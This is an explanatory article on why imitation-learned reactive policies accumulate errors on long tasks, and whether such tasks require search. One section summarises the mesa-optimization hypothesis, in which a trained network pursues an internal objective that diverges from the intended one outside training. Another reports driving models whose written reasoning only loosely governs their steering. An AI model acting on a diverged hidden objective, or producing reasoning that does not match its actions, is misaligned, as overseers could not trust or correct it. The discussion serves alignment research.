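# Compounding error in imitation-learned reactive policies on long, novel sequences

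## Imitation learning, reactive policies and search

Imitation learning trains a machine to do a task by having it copy someone who can already do it. It suits tasks where good behavior is easy to demonstrate but hard to define with a precise score. Its uses include robotics, self-driving cars and text generation (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*).

Driving is one of the oldest applications of imitation learning. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted van at Carnegie Mellon University around 1990. Its input was a camera image shrunk to 30 by 32 pixels, and each of its 30 output units represented a steering direction between sharp left and sharp right. A person drove the van at about 4 miles per hour for about five minutes while a training program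 adjusted the network until its output matched the person's steering. The network could then steer the van by itself at up to 20 miles per hour, including on stretches of road that were not in its training data.

### Learning to steer from a driver

The van illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. Its *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, including things no camera shows, such as a cyclist behind a parked truck. An *observation* is what the sensors deliver, here 960 pixel values. An *action* is one steering command. A *policy* is a rule that maps what an agent observes to the action it takes, so ALVINN's trained network is a policy. The *expert* is the person or program whose actions the learner copies. Foster and colleagues allow the expert to be any policy, even a bad one, and a learner that perfectly copies a careless driver will also drive carelessly.

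The *horizon*, written $T$, is the number of decisions in one task, and it can be large even when the task is short. ALVINN processed 25 images a second, so driving half a mile at the van's top speed, which took 90 seconds, required 2,250 steering decisions.

*Cost* measures how badly the task goes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give each action $a$ in each state $s$ a cost $C(s,a)$ between 0 and 1. For the van this might be 1 for every decision that puts a wheel off the road and 0 otherwise. The total cost of a policy $\pi$ is then

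$$J(\pi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_\pi^t}\big[C(s,\pi(s))\big]$$

where $d_\pi^t$ is the distribution of states at step $t$ when $\pi$ itself has done all the driving up to that point.

*Behavior cloning*, the simplest form of imitation learning, minimizes something else. It is supervised learning of the expert's action from the situations the expert visited: collect pairs of observation and expert action, then pick the policy that disagrees with the expert least on those pairs. If $\ell(s,\pi)$ measures the disagreement in state $s$, and $\pi^*$ is the expert, the result is

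$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi^*}}\big[\ell(s,\pi)\big]$$

The training formula averages over the states that the expert's driving leads to, while the cost formula adds up over the states that the copy's own driving leads to. Once the copy has strayed, these states can be quite different.

Pomerleau saw early that a person who keeps to the middle of the road never demonstrates how to get back to it. His software shifted and rotated each camera image to make 14 more, in which the van appeared to be up to 1.25 meters off its line or up to 6 degrees askew, and he paired each with a steering direction that would correct the error. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, trained a much larger network at the chipmaker NVIDIA to turn the pixels of one front camera into steering commands, with the human steering angle as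 the only training signal. According to *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (2017), the training data for NVIDIA's PilotNet included simulated off-center views with corrected steering, as Pomerleau's had.

### Reaction, memory and search

ALVINN's network maps an image to a steering direction in one forward pass. It is a *reactive policy*, meaning a policy that computes its action directly from the current observation, or a short history of observations, without comparing alternative futures. *When to Plan* (Labiosa and Hanna, 2026) uses the term in much the same way, for a network that produces an action in a single forward pass.

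*Memory* is a separate property, which a policy has if observations from before a short fixed window can still affect what it does. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) formally defines a history-dependent policy as one that maps a whole sequence of observations to an action. ALVINN once had a little memory, in a single unit that carried over how bright the road had been, relative to its surroundings, in the previous image. Pomerleau removed the unit because following a road did not require it. Memory is necessary for handling the cyclist behind the truck, because if the cyclist rode out of view several seconds ago, the current image is the same as on an empty street, and a policy without memory has to steer the same way in both cases.

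How much a policy needs memory depends on how much of the state its sensors capture. When they capture all of it, some memoryless policy always does as well as any policy with memory, a standard result that *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) restates. When they don't, the best memoryless policy can, in the worst case, be arbitrarily worse than the best policy with memory. However, *Future memories are not needed for large classes of POMDPs* (2022) reports that on 60% of its test problems, the best memoryless policy came within 20% of the best history-dependent one.

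*Search*, also called decision-time planning, means generating several candidate actions or plans at run time, evaluating their outcomes and choosing among them. In a common version, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls receding horizon control, the system plans from the current state to a fixed depth, carries out only the first action, takes a new observation and plans again. For example, a van might consider five steering arcs, predict where each would put it in three seconds, score each prediction against the edge of the road, start along the best arc, and repeat the process when the next image arrives. This requires a way to predict the results of an action, called a model, which ALVINN neither had nor needed.

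Memory and search are independent. A van can keep track of the hidden cyclist and still turn that record into a steering command in one pass, while the five-arc van can search afresh at every image and retain nothing. A system with a destination may or may not search. Pomerleau was adding a map module so that ALVINN could make "goal-oriented decisions such as which way to turn at intersections". The module would be searching if it compared routes, but only reacting if it stored a rule for each junction.

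Labiosa and Hanna account for the time search takes by counting one unit for each action and a further $\alpha$ units for each step of planning. At their usual setting of $\alpha = 0.5$, planning and taking ten steps takes 15 units, while ten reactive steps take 10. Their planner gives good actions everywhere, while the reactive policy does well only in situations like those it trained on. The researchers built this difference into the setup by giving the planner an accurate model of the world and deliberately training the reactive policy on only half of the tasks. Their experiments study how to divide work between two such components, not how badly a reactive policy must do in unfamiliar situations.

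### Hard cases

In its purest form, a reactive policy is a lookup table that lists an action for every possible observation. Nobody could build one for ALVINN's camera, because the table would need about $10^{289}$ rows even if every pixel were either black or white. If the policy has memory, each row represents a history of observations, and the number of rows grows exponentially with the length of the history. A neural network is a compact substitute that also returns an action, right or wrong, for images that no one has recorded.

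If a search program had worked out every row of the table in advance, the table would contain the results of search but would not perform any. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, discuss a similar case, a network that emulates a planner almost perfectly, and ask whether a definition of planning should exclude it. They distinguish the mechanism of planning (explicit look-ahead) from its effect (foresight), and they measure the effect by testing whether an agent copes with new layouts, learns from little data and improves when it gets more time to think. Search, in the sense of generating and comparing candidates, is a mechanism, so the table does not search, however good its entries are. It would also fail the thinking-time test, because more time would not change its answer. Similar cases occur in practice, such as the reactive policy in *When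 to Plan*, which is a behavior clone of a planner.

The best-known examples come from chess. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish 16, a chess engine that searches, to evaluate positions from 10 million human games, then trained networks on the evaluations. Memorization cannot explain the results, since only 1.33% of the test puzzles' starting positions appeared in the training data. The networks are "searchless" in that they build no tree of future moves, but the strongest is not a clear case of a reactive policy. It scores every legal move, around 30 in a typical position, by its predicted outcome and plays the one with the highest score. On a strict reading, this is a minimal search, one move deep. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) distinguish such one-move lookups from networks that output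 a move in a single pass.

Networks that choose a move in a single pass are strong too, but search still improves them a lot. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, normally combines a network with a tree search, and its newer networks learn to imitate how often that search visits each move. In the tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, an earlier Leela network that output moves in one pass rated 2292 on the Elo scale and solved 88.6% of the puzzles. With 400 search simulations per move, the engine rated 2858 and solved 99.6%. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program on which Leela's design is based, went from 1777 to 2470 with search. A gap of 400 points means that the stronger side scores roughly ten points for each point the weaker side scores. Without any search, a later Leela network won all five games against a human rated above 2100, according to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level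 Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026). The "grandmaster" in that title is doubtful. Miłosz and colleagues prefer "master", because the ratings behind such labels come from fast online games or from play against other engines, and no one has tested these networks at classical time controls.

In chess, a failure caused by missing memory can also look like a failure to search. A game is drawn if the same position occurs three times. The networks of Ruoss and colleagues received only the current position, so they could accidentally allow such draws while winning, and the researchers had to add an external check. A tree search given the same input would have had the same problem, because the current position doesn't record how often it has occurred.

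The hardest case to classify is a language model that writes out its reasoning before it acts. Each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next, so the text serves as a kind of memory. If the text sets out several options, predicts how each would turn out and picks one, the whole process is a search, even though the network produces each word in a single pass. But a lot of reasoning text doesn't compare options in this way.

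Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, model thinking without any prediction of outcomes. They treat a thought as an action that changes the agent's internal state but not its environment. In their toy example, an agent stands in a corridor of ten cells with a reward at the right-hand end. The agent has two internal states, and its initial policy walks away from the reward in one and toward it in the other. Training first produces a policy that switches internal state and then walks to the reward. With more training, the agent stops switching and just walks right. Thinking in this model selects among behaviors that the policy already contains. It helps only while the policy is still imperfect, because every thought delays the reward.

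When models do explore alternatives in writing, they may do it poorly. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) found in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* that the reasoning models of that year went back over options they had already explored, took invalid steps, and performed much worse as problems became more complex.

The action also may not follow from the text. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, say that an agent plans only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and the plans influence what it does. The last condition can't be taken for granted in self-driving cars. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) is a modern descendant of ALVINN. It takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, writes a short explanation, and then outputs a path for the next six seconds. Its developers report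 up to 12% better planning accuracy in difficult cases than a version that outputs only the path.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested whether a driving model's written explanation controls its steering. They rewrote the explanations of four models. In the most responsive, Alpamayo-1.5, changing the explanation's meaning moved the path at most about a fifth as far as blanking out the cameras did. When that model's unedited text announced a move to the left or right, the path ended on the announced side in only 71 of 155 scenes. This direction test is crude because it considers only where the path ends, so a small move to the left on a road that bends right could count as a contradiction. The rewriting test doesn't have that weakness, and it also showed only a loose connection.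 A model can evidently produce text that reads like deliberation while steering mostly by its camera input.

A policy is called "reactive" when the surrounding program gives it an observation and gets back an action without comparing alternatives. The network may still plan while computing that action. Bush and colleagues found evidence that a network with no explicit model of its world forms and evaluates plans internally.

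Policies trained by imitation often fail on long tasks that differ from their training data, and researchers disagree about what these policies lack. Some argue that they need search, because long sequences of actions are almost always new and no set of reactions can cover them. The policies may instead need memory, or they may need only more data and some feedback on their own mistakes.

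## The argument that long novel sequences require search

The argument for search starts from how quickly the number of possible sequences grows with their length. Suppose a kitchen robot has ten skills, such as opening a drawer or picking up a cup, and each task is a sequence of skills. There are 1,000 possible sequences of three skills, so a team could demonstrate them all. But there are 10 billion sequences of ten skills and $10^{20}$ of twenty. A million different demonstrations would cover one in 10,000 of the ten-skill sequences and one in $10^{14}$ of the twenty-skill ones. Most of these sequences make no sense, since a robot can't put down a cup it never picked up, but excluding them only means the problem appears at longer lengths. If only three skills made sense at each point, there would still be about 3.5 billion sequences of twenty skills and $10^{19}$ of forty.

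The *novelty argument* goes from counts like these to a conclusion about what happens inside successful systems:

1. The number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length.
2. Training therefore covers a vanishing share of them.
3. A reactive policy, which doesn't compare alternative futures, does well only on what training covered.
4. Search can work out a response to a new case at run time.
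5. So training for success on long novel tasks favors systems that search internally.

Premise 1 is arithmetic. Premise 2 follows for *possible* sequences, but people don't set tasks at random. A robot that makes coffee in the same order every morning may never encounter a sequence outside its training data. The argument therefore applies only to tasks that are new. Most of the disagreement is about premises 3 and 4 and whether the conclusion follows from them.

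### Search as a response to diversity

The numbered version is a reconstruction. Its second half comes mostly from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), who asked when training would produce a system that is itself an optimizer. They define an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective represented inside the system, and they call a trained network that does this a *mesa-optimizer*. Such a network worries them because the programmers never write its internal objective. Training selects only for good performance, so the network could end up with an objective that matches the intended one during training but differs from it elsewhere.

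In their passage on generalization, Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Reliable performance requires a minimum number of bits. These can come from training, which tunes the policy in advance, or from search by the trained system at run time.

They then model the trade-off. Training has $P$ bits to spend on $N$ different task instances, each of which needs a completely distinct policy. It costs $f(x)$ bits to produce a system that can contribute $x$ bits of its own by searching. Training has to divide whatever is left among all $N$ instances, while the system can devote its full $x$ bits to whichever instance it faces. The best amount of search is then

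$$x^* = \arg\max_x\ \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Suppose $P$ is 1,000 bits, and building in search uses 600 of them but gives every instance the equivalent of 20 bits. With 10 instances, tuning alone gives each instance 100 bits, while building in search gives each $400/10 + 20 = 60$. With 100 instances, tuning alone gives each 10 bits and building in search gives each 24. Building in search is better when there are more than 30 instances.

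Hubinger and colleagues state premise 4 almost outright and offer the conclusion as a hypothesis. Premise 3 corresponds to their assumption that every instance needs its own policy, so tuning for one instance doesn't help with the others. The first two premises are mostly missing. Hubinger and colleagues attribute the value of search in chess and Go to the branching nature of those games, but their $N$ is the number of task varieties, and they don't tie it to the length of a task.

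In *dxu's shortform*, the pseudonymous writer dxu argues that as the horizon grows, the possible routes to an outcome become so numerous and complex that it is easier to specify the outcome than to constrain the route. dxu also argues that in complex environments, search-like reasoning about the outcome will generally outperform simple rules about the route, unless the reasoning takes too much computation. In practice, dxu expects the best systems to combine the two.

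Hubinger and colleagues say that their model makes "many questionable simplifying assumptions". The most important is that each instance needs a distinct policy. A commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the version of the passage posted online in 2019, pointed out that the language model GPT-2 did well on many tasks with a single policy for predicting text. If groups of instances can share a policy, training has to divide its effort only by the number of groups. In the example above, even a billion instances would favor tuning, by 100 bits to 60, if they fell into ten groups. In this model, new tasks favor search only if they also need new policies.

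Another reader disputed the assumption that the effort needed to build a searcher doesn't depend on the environment. The reader argued that efficient search relies on knowledge of the domain, and that many problems that are hard in general become easy only when they have special structure. One author agreed that the effort would vary, but expected environments to differ more in how much optimization they require.

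### Soares on long tasks and "wanting"

AI systems in 2023 were poor at long-horizon tasks, such as novel engineering projects or a book series with lots of foreshadowing, and they also didn't seem to want much. In a related argument that year, the alignment researcher Nate Soares claimed that these were more or less the same fact. Obstacles keep coming up during a long project, so a system that finishes the project must keep turning back toward its target. Soares described this observable persistence as wanting "in the behaviorist sense" and expressly made no claim about the system's internal states.

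His claim is therefore weaker than the conclusion of the novelty argument, because a system can keep returning to a target without comparing alternatives. A thermostat does this in a small way. A driving network like ALVINN does too, if it steers back toward the middle of the lane from either side. A lookup table with the right entry for every obstacle would do it perfectly.

Soares came closer to a claim about mechanism in another comment, on planning biological experiments. A complete plan made in advance would need a branch for every possible result, and this tree quickly becomes too big to write down. This is the same explosion as in premise 1, with observations in place of actions. A reasoner compresses the tree because it has to digest only the results that actually occur. This argument rules out fixed plans but not reactive policies, which also receive each result as it occurs and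 have to respond only to that one. We can't infer from the size of the tree whether a reactive policy can respond well without reasoning.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that Soares had overstated the link between long tasks and wanting. He argued that a system good at finding actions that lead to X need not want X in the sense that matters for AI risk, because it would help with Y if asked about Y instead. Language models could already suggest ways around obstacles when asked, and users could change the goal by changing the prompt. Christiano also doubted that foreshadowing was a special ability, because an author can decide what will happen, write it down, and then plant hints while writing the story.

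Some readers defended Soares by saying that a prompted model does want things in his sense, and that whether people can see and control those wants is a separate question. Christiano answered that the arguments for AI risk depend on people being unable to control or test what the AI wants, so such a weak sense of wanting can't support those arguments.

This exchange does not settle whether a system must search to succeed at long tasks. Christiano's recipe for foreshadowing relies on a written note, which is a form of memory. A writer could follow the recipe whether they compared ten endings before writing the note or took the first that came to mind.

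### Could heuristics be enough?

A commenter on the post by Hubinger and colleagues attacked premise 3 more directly. The commenter expected that, with enough capacity and training, a very large bundle of learned heuristics could play chess well, and that adding search would still improve it. Later results with Leela's chess networks fit both predictions, since the networks are strong in a single pass and stronger with search. A co-author replied that the difference was one of degree, because heuristics do well and optimization does better. The commenter then claimed more boldly that heuristics alone are enough for any level of performance.

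Another reader replied by describing a game that starts with a string of text. On each turn, a player adds A or B to the end, and a scrambling function called SHA-256 then replaces the whole string with a new one. After ten turns, the first bit of the result decides who wins.

The benefit of search is clearest in the solo version with a random starting string. A player who can't predict the scrambling wins half the time. One who computes both outcomes on the last turn wins 75% of the time, and looking ahead over the last three turns raises this to 99.6%. Heuristics don't help, because SHA-256 turns similar strings into unrelated ones, so experience with one string is no guide to the next. A network could win by computing the outcomes in its own layers, but then it would be searching internally, as the novelty argument predicts.

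The commenter accepted the counterexample and limited the claim to "realistic" tasks, but admitted having no definition of them, which leaves the claim's scope unclear. Still, the game suggests that premise 3 holds where similar situations require unrelated actions. It is much weaker for a task like driving, where a new bend in the road usually resembles an old one and needs similar steering.

The same commenter also questioned premise 4. Search handles new cases only if the system can identify its options, predict their consequences accurately and evaluate those consequences correctly. AlphaZero could search well because it had the exact rules of its games. A kitchen robot has no such rules and would normally have to learn from data what its actions do. A van that compares five steering arcs but has no data on how it moves on snow may choose the wrong one. So a searching system can fail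 in a new situation for the same reason a reactive one does, which is that the training data didn't cover it.

### Would training produce inner search?

Even if search helps with long novel tasks, training still has to produce a network that searches. Hubinger and colleagues gave a second reason to expect that it will, which doesn't depend on novelty. Training tends to favor simple programs, and a general method for solving mazes can be much shorter than a list of every turn in one long maze.

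Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, objected that program length is the wrong measure. Search programs are short because they leave the work until run time, but a neural network has a fixed amount of computation for each output. In his example, a network can take no more than 50 steps one after another, each with 100 million multiply-adds, and can hold only 100 kilobytes in working memory. If the network uses some of that on candidates it then rejects, it has less left for a better direct policy. Vendrov made an exception for domains with few regularities to exploit, such as randomized mazes. Hubinger and colleagues had themselves expected that a penalty on running time would discourage inner search.

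John Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search*, replied that efficient search solves an easier version of the problem first and uses the solution to narrow down the full one, rather than generating whole plans and throwing most of them away. For example, someone planning a trip to the grocery store first looks for a free hour, because time is the tightest constraint, and then picks a store near wherever they will be. This method works for many kinds of problem, so a search process can be both general and efficient.

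In the comments on that post, Thane Ruthenis added that agents in the real world often face novel situations for which they couldn't have memorized even a nearly correct response. If failure is fatal, he argued, this puts direct pressure on them to become general. Vendrov said that Wentworth's post had moved him substantially toward expecting efficient inner search, though he still rejected the argument from short programs.

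Part of this dispute is about what "search" means. Wentworth counts as search any process that takes in a wide range of problems and returns plans that solve them. Oliver Sourbut objected that this seems to include solving equations by inverting a matrix, which involves no comparison of candidates. A network could therefore be a general problem solver in Wentworth's sense without generating options and choosing among them. Intermediate cases may be the most common. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicts a "messy stack of heuristics combined with search-like abilities", which is close to what dxu expects.

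The premises also don't establish that the search must be *internal*, as the conclusion claims. A chess engine's tree search runs in ordinary code outside its network, and a language model can compare options in its written reasoning. Hubinger and colleagues noted that building search into a system by hand might reduce the benefit of learning it inside the network. Long novel tasks could therefore require search without producing a mesa-optimizer.

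### What the failures of cloned policies can show

The argument starts from the number of possible sequences, but a reactive policy chooses actions based on states. A robot that can move in four directions on a grid of 100 squares has about a trillion possible sequences of 20 moves, yet a policy for reaching one square needs only 100 entries, one for each square the robot might be on. The robot can follow a route it has never taken without meeting an unfamiliar state. On this objection, training has to cover the states the robot can reach, and their number may grow slowly or not at all as tasks get longer. The objection is weaker when a new order of actions leaves the world in a new condition, such as a cup lying on its side when it was upright in every demonstration, or when the right action depends on earlier events that the robot can no longer observe.

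Cloned policies don't search, and their failures in situations outside their training data look like good evidence for premise 3. A behavior clone can agree with its expert almost perfectly in the situations the expert visited, then make one small mistake, reach a situation that no demonstration included, and do worse from there. Robots also often fail when they have to combine familiar skills in a new order.

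But a cloned policy that drifts off course is failing in unfamiliar states, even though the task itself may be familiar. Pomerleau addressed this problem without search by using shifted camera images to supply the missing data.

A failed reactive policy lacks search, but it may also lack examples of recovery, a record of earlier observations or enough training. Its failure alone can't show which of these would have helped. A similar dispute arose over language models in 2025, when Shojaee and colleagues found that reasoning models' performance collapsed once problems passed a certain complexity. They took this to be an intrinsic limit of step-by-step written reasoning. In *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) accepted that the collapse was real but argued that experimental artifacts undermined this explanation.

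If performance improves after search is added, that doesn't prove that the search itself caused it, because search usually comes with a model that predicts the results of actions. Labiosa and Hanna's planner, for example, could compare plans, but it also had better information than their reactive policy. To isolate the effect of search, an experiment would have to give both systems the same information and the same feedback on their own mistakes, and vary only whether they compare alternatives before acting.

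## Covariate shift and the quadratic growth of error

A program that labels photographs has no influence on which photograph it sees next, even if it mistakes a cat for a fox. Its developers can therefore test it on 10,000 labeled photographs held back from training and, if it gets 1% of them wrong, expect about 1% errors in use, as long as users' photographs are similar to the ones in the test.

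This reasoning fails for a policy that acts. If ALVINN steers slightly too far left, the next camera image shows the road from that position, and ALVINN's response to that image affects the one after. *Covariate shift* is a difference between the situations in a policy's training data and those it meets in use. It can have an outside cause, such as snow on roads that a driver recorded in summer. In imitation learning, the policy's own actions also cause it. Supervised learning assumes that training and test examples come independently from the same distribution. Ross and Bagnell (2010) pointed out in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that a learned policy breaks this assumption because it influences its own future inputs.

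*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a linear function that learned to steer a car in a racing game by copying a human player, turning screenshots into steering angles. The function was accurate enough for the job, and its error on held-out screenshots was close to its training error, so overfitting wasn't the problem. The car still left the track three or four times per lap, and no amount of recorded driving fixed this. Like Pomerleau's drivers, the human rarely strayed toward the edge, so the training data had few examples from there, and a small error that took the car there often led to a worse one.

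The loop can be even more direct when a policy's inputs include its own previous action. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) describe a self-driving car with this problem in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*. Someone who is braking usually keeps braking, so the previous action predicts the next one very well in the training data. But once the car brakes by mistake, it keeps braking. In an extreme case, if the human driver switched pedals once in 100 decisions, a policy that always repeats its previous action would agree with the recordings 99% of the time but never switch pedals in use.

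### The quadratic bound

The *per-step error*, written $\epsilon$, is the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's in situations the expert visits, averaged over the $T$ steps of the task. We might hope for about $T\epsilon$ mistakes per task, as in ordinary supervised learning. Ross and Bagnell proved a weaker guarantee. If each step costs between 0 and 1, and $J$ is the expected total cost, then

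$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

Doubling the length of the task therefore quadruples the extra cost that the bound allows.

To see why this holds, imagine the expert and the learner driving identical cars from the same starting point, with the same traffic and gusts of wind. While they choose the same actions, they stay in the same states and accumulate the same loss. They diverge only when the learner makes its first mistake. Until then, the learner has seen only states the expert visits, so the error rate on those states still applies.

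Suppose that this rate is $\epsilon$ at every step. The chance that the learner has made a mistake by step $t$ is then at most $t\epsilon$, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. At step $t$, a learner with no mistakes so far pays exactly what the expert pays, while a learner that has made one pays at most 1 more. The expected extra cost at step $t$ is therefore at most $t\epsilon$, and adding up the steps gives

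$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} t\epsilon = \frac{T(T+1)}{2}\,\epsilon \le T^2\epsilon$$

The full $T^2$ is needed when mistakes are more likely at some steps than at others. Since $\epsilon$ is the average chance of a mistake over $T$ steps, the chances at the individual steps add up to $T\epsilon$, and all of this could fall on the first step. The extra cost could then be $T\epsilon$ at each of the $T$ steps, or $T^2\epsilon$ in total.

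One factor of $T$ comes from the number of steps at which the learner can make a mistake, and the other from the number of remaining steps that the mistake can affect. *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2019) found the same two factors in tasks with no fixed end. There, researchers usually multiply a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, and an "effective horizon" of $1/(1-\gamma)$ replaces $T$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the effective horizon is 100 steps, so disagreeing with the expert 0.1% of the time can shift up to 10% of the learner's states and actions. If each step is worth between −1 and 1, that shift can reduce the learner's total reward by up to 20 units. Bagnell recommends reading $T$ in a similar way even when a task has a fixed length, as the time over which one mistake can keep having effects.

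The guarantee is very weak for long tasks. ALVINN made 2,250 steering decisions in half a mile. For the bound to ensure at most one extra bad decision on average over that distance, the per-step error would have to be below about one in 5 million, or one disagreement in 56 hours of the expert's driving. Without compounding, one in 2,250 would be enough, or one disagreement every 90 seconds.

The theorem assumes that the policy is tested on the same task it was trained on. The starting conditions, the roads and the car's response to steering are the same for the learner as for the expert, so the entire shift comes from the learner's own actions. A policy can therefore fail badly at a long task that contains nothing new. If the task is also new, as when a robot has to combine known skills in a new order, there is a further shift and the theorem gives no guarantee, so a policy with a per-step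 error of 1% on the old task could have any error rate on the new one.

The proof also holds for any learner with a per-step error of $\epsilon$, including one that chooses its actions by searching.

### A car that cannot return to the road

Suppose that a car leaves the road with probability 0.01 at each step, can never get back, and pays 1 for every step it spends off the road. The chance that it has left by step $t$ is $1 - 0.99^t$, so the expected cost over $T$ steps is

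$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(1-0.99^t\big) = T - 99\,\big(1-0.99^T\big)$$

For $T = 100$ this is $100 - 99 \times 0.634$, or about 37.2. If the car were just as likely to make a first mistake but got back onto the road before its next decision, each mistake would add 1 to the total, and the expected total would be $100 \times 0.01 = 1$.

| Steps ($T$) | Bound ($T^2\epsilon$) | Cost if the car never returns | Cost if it returns at once |
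|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 37.2 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 901 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 9,901 | 100 |

The cost grows almost quadratically at first, then almost linearly. Going from 10 steps to 20 multiplies it by 3.7, close to the factor of 4 that quadratic growth would give. Going from 1,000 steps to 2,000 multiplies it by 2.1. The change comes at around $1/\epsilon = 100$ steps, the average number before the car leaves the road. After many more steps than that, the car is almost certainly off the road already, so each further step adds about 1 to the cost.

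The bound is useless beyond 100 steps because it exceeds $T$, the maximum total loss for any policy. The theorem therefore matters mainly for policies so accurate that they would usually complete the task without a mistake.

### How tight the bound is

Some policies reach the bound. Ross and Bagnell constructed a task in which the learner's cost is exactly $(1-\epsilon T)J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$. This is the cost of a learner that goes wrong at its first decision with probability $\epsilon T$ and, if it does, incurs a cost of 1 at every step. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2020) showed that the quadratic rate is also unavoidable in the worst case for tasks with no fixed end. Its example has only three states, a starting state and two that the system can never leave.

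Errors can also persist without any such trap. Ross and colleagues cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen, in which a program learns to predict the next item in a sequence from the correct previous item. In use, it has to work from its own previous prediction. For example, suppose that the correct sequence is a string of identical binary digits, and the program copies the previous digit but flips it by mistake with probability $\epsilon$. After one flip, all of its digits are wrong until it flips again. Digit number $t$ is wrong if the program has flipped an odd number of times by then, so the expected number of wrong digits is

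$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{t}}{2}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, this is about 29 wrong digits, compared with only one if the program were given the correct previous digit each time. For small $\epsilon$, the number of wrong digits grows with $T^2$. On long sequences, about half of the digits are wrong, because the program is about as likely to have flipped an even number of times as an odd number.

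These examples show that a policy with per-step error $\epsilon$ can do this badly, but not that a sensible learning method would produce such a policy. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, noticed that behavior cloning solves Ross and Bagnell's task perfectly after a single demonstration. They then asked how well any learning method could do with $N$ demonstrations in a world with $|\mathcal{S}|$ states. Their answer was that for every method there is some task on which it loses at least about

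$$\frac{|\mathcal{S}|\,T^2}{N}$$

relative to the expert, up to a constant factor and a maximum of $T$. When the expert always takes the same action in the same state and at the same step, behavior cloning matches this rate, so no other method can improve on its worst case by more than a constant factor. Keeping the loss fixed while doubling the length of the task takes four times as many demonstrations.

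The hard task resembles the road with no way back. In every ordinary state, the expert's action leads to a new state drawn at random, and any other action may lead to a dead end that earns no reward for the rest of the task. One state is common, and each of the others is drawn with probability $1/(N+1)$. A given rare state therefore has about a 37% chance of never appearing at a given step in any of the $N$ demonstrations, and a learner that reaches a state missing from the demonstrations at that step has to guess. The expert can follow a different rule at every step, so seeing its action in a state at step 5 doesn't help the learner in the same state at step 50. This is a strong assumption, and Foster and colleagues question how general the quadratic rate is.

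The limit still applies if the learner can ask the expert for the right action while it practices. In the hard task, a learner that deviates from the expert's action reaches the dead end and learns nothing more in that attempt. It learns most by following the expert, which gives it the same information as a demonstration. In other tasks, expert feedback on the learner's mistakes can help a great deal, but only if the expert could still recover from them.

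Search at run time wouldn't overcome the limit either, because this learner has no basis for predicting where an action leads from a state that isn't in the data.

Knowing in advance how the world responds to actions does help. Rajaraman and colleagues designed a method for a learner with this knowledge. It splits the demonstrations into two halves and copies the expert exactly in every state that appears in the first half. For the remaining states, it computes where different actions would lead and selects those that make its runs through unfamiliar states match those in the second half as closely as possible. The loss grows no faster than $|\mathcal{S}|\,T^{3/2}/N$, which for 100 steps is a tenfold improvement over quadratic growth, ignoring constants.

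All of these calculations happen before the policy runs. The finished policy takes the current state and step number and returns an action, so it is still reactive. At least in this setting, the reduction in compounding comes from information about the world, and a reactive policy can benefit from that information without searching at run time.

### Compounding error and a constant failure rate

Performance on long tasks can fall steeply even if errors don't compound. If a task requires every step to be right, and each step independently goes wrong with probability $\epsilon$, the chance of completing $T$ steps is $(1-\epsilon)^T$. With a 1% error rate, this is 90% for 10 steps, 37% for 100 and about 0.004% for 1,000. The chance falls here only because longer tasks have more steps that can go wrong.

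Suppose one policy makes a mistake on 1% of its steps, whatever has happened before. A second policy also starts at 1%, but its first mistake takes it into unfamiliar states, where it gets half of its steps wrong. The two policies are equally likely to finish a run of any given length without a mistake, and for 100 steps that chance is 37%. But over 100 steps, the first averages one mistake per run and the second averages 19. If a single mistake counts as failure, both policies have the same success rate despite this difference.

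To detect compounding, we need to score individual steps and compare the error rate before the first mistake with the rate after it. This comparison can mislead when early and late errors share a cause. Heavy rain, for example, could cause errors throughout a drive, so drives with an early mistake would have more mistakes later even if the first did not cause the others. To avoid this problem, we could start the van a meter off its line on a random half of its drives. If it makes more errors on those drives, the displacement is the cause.

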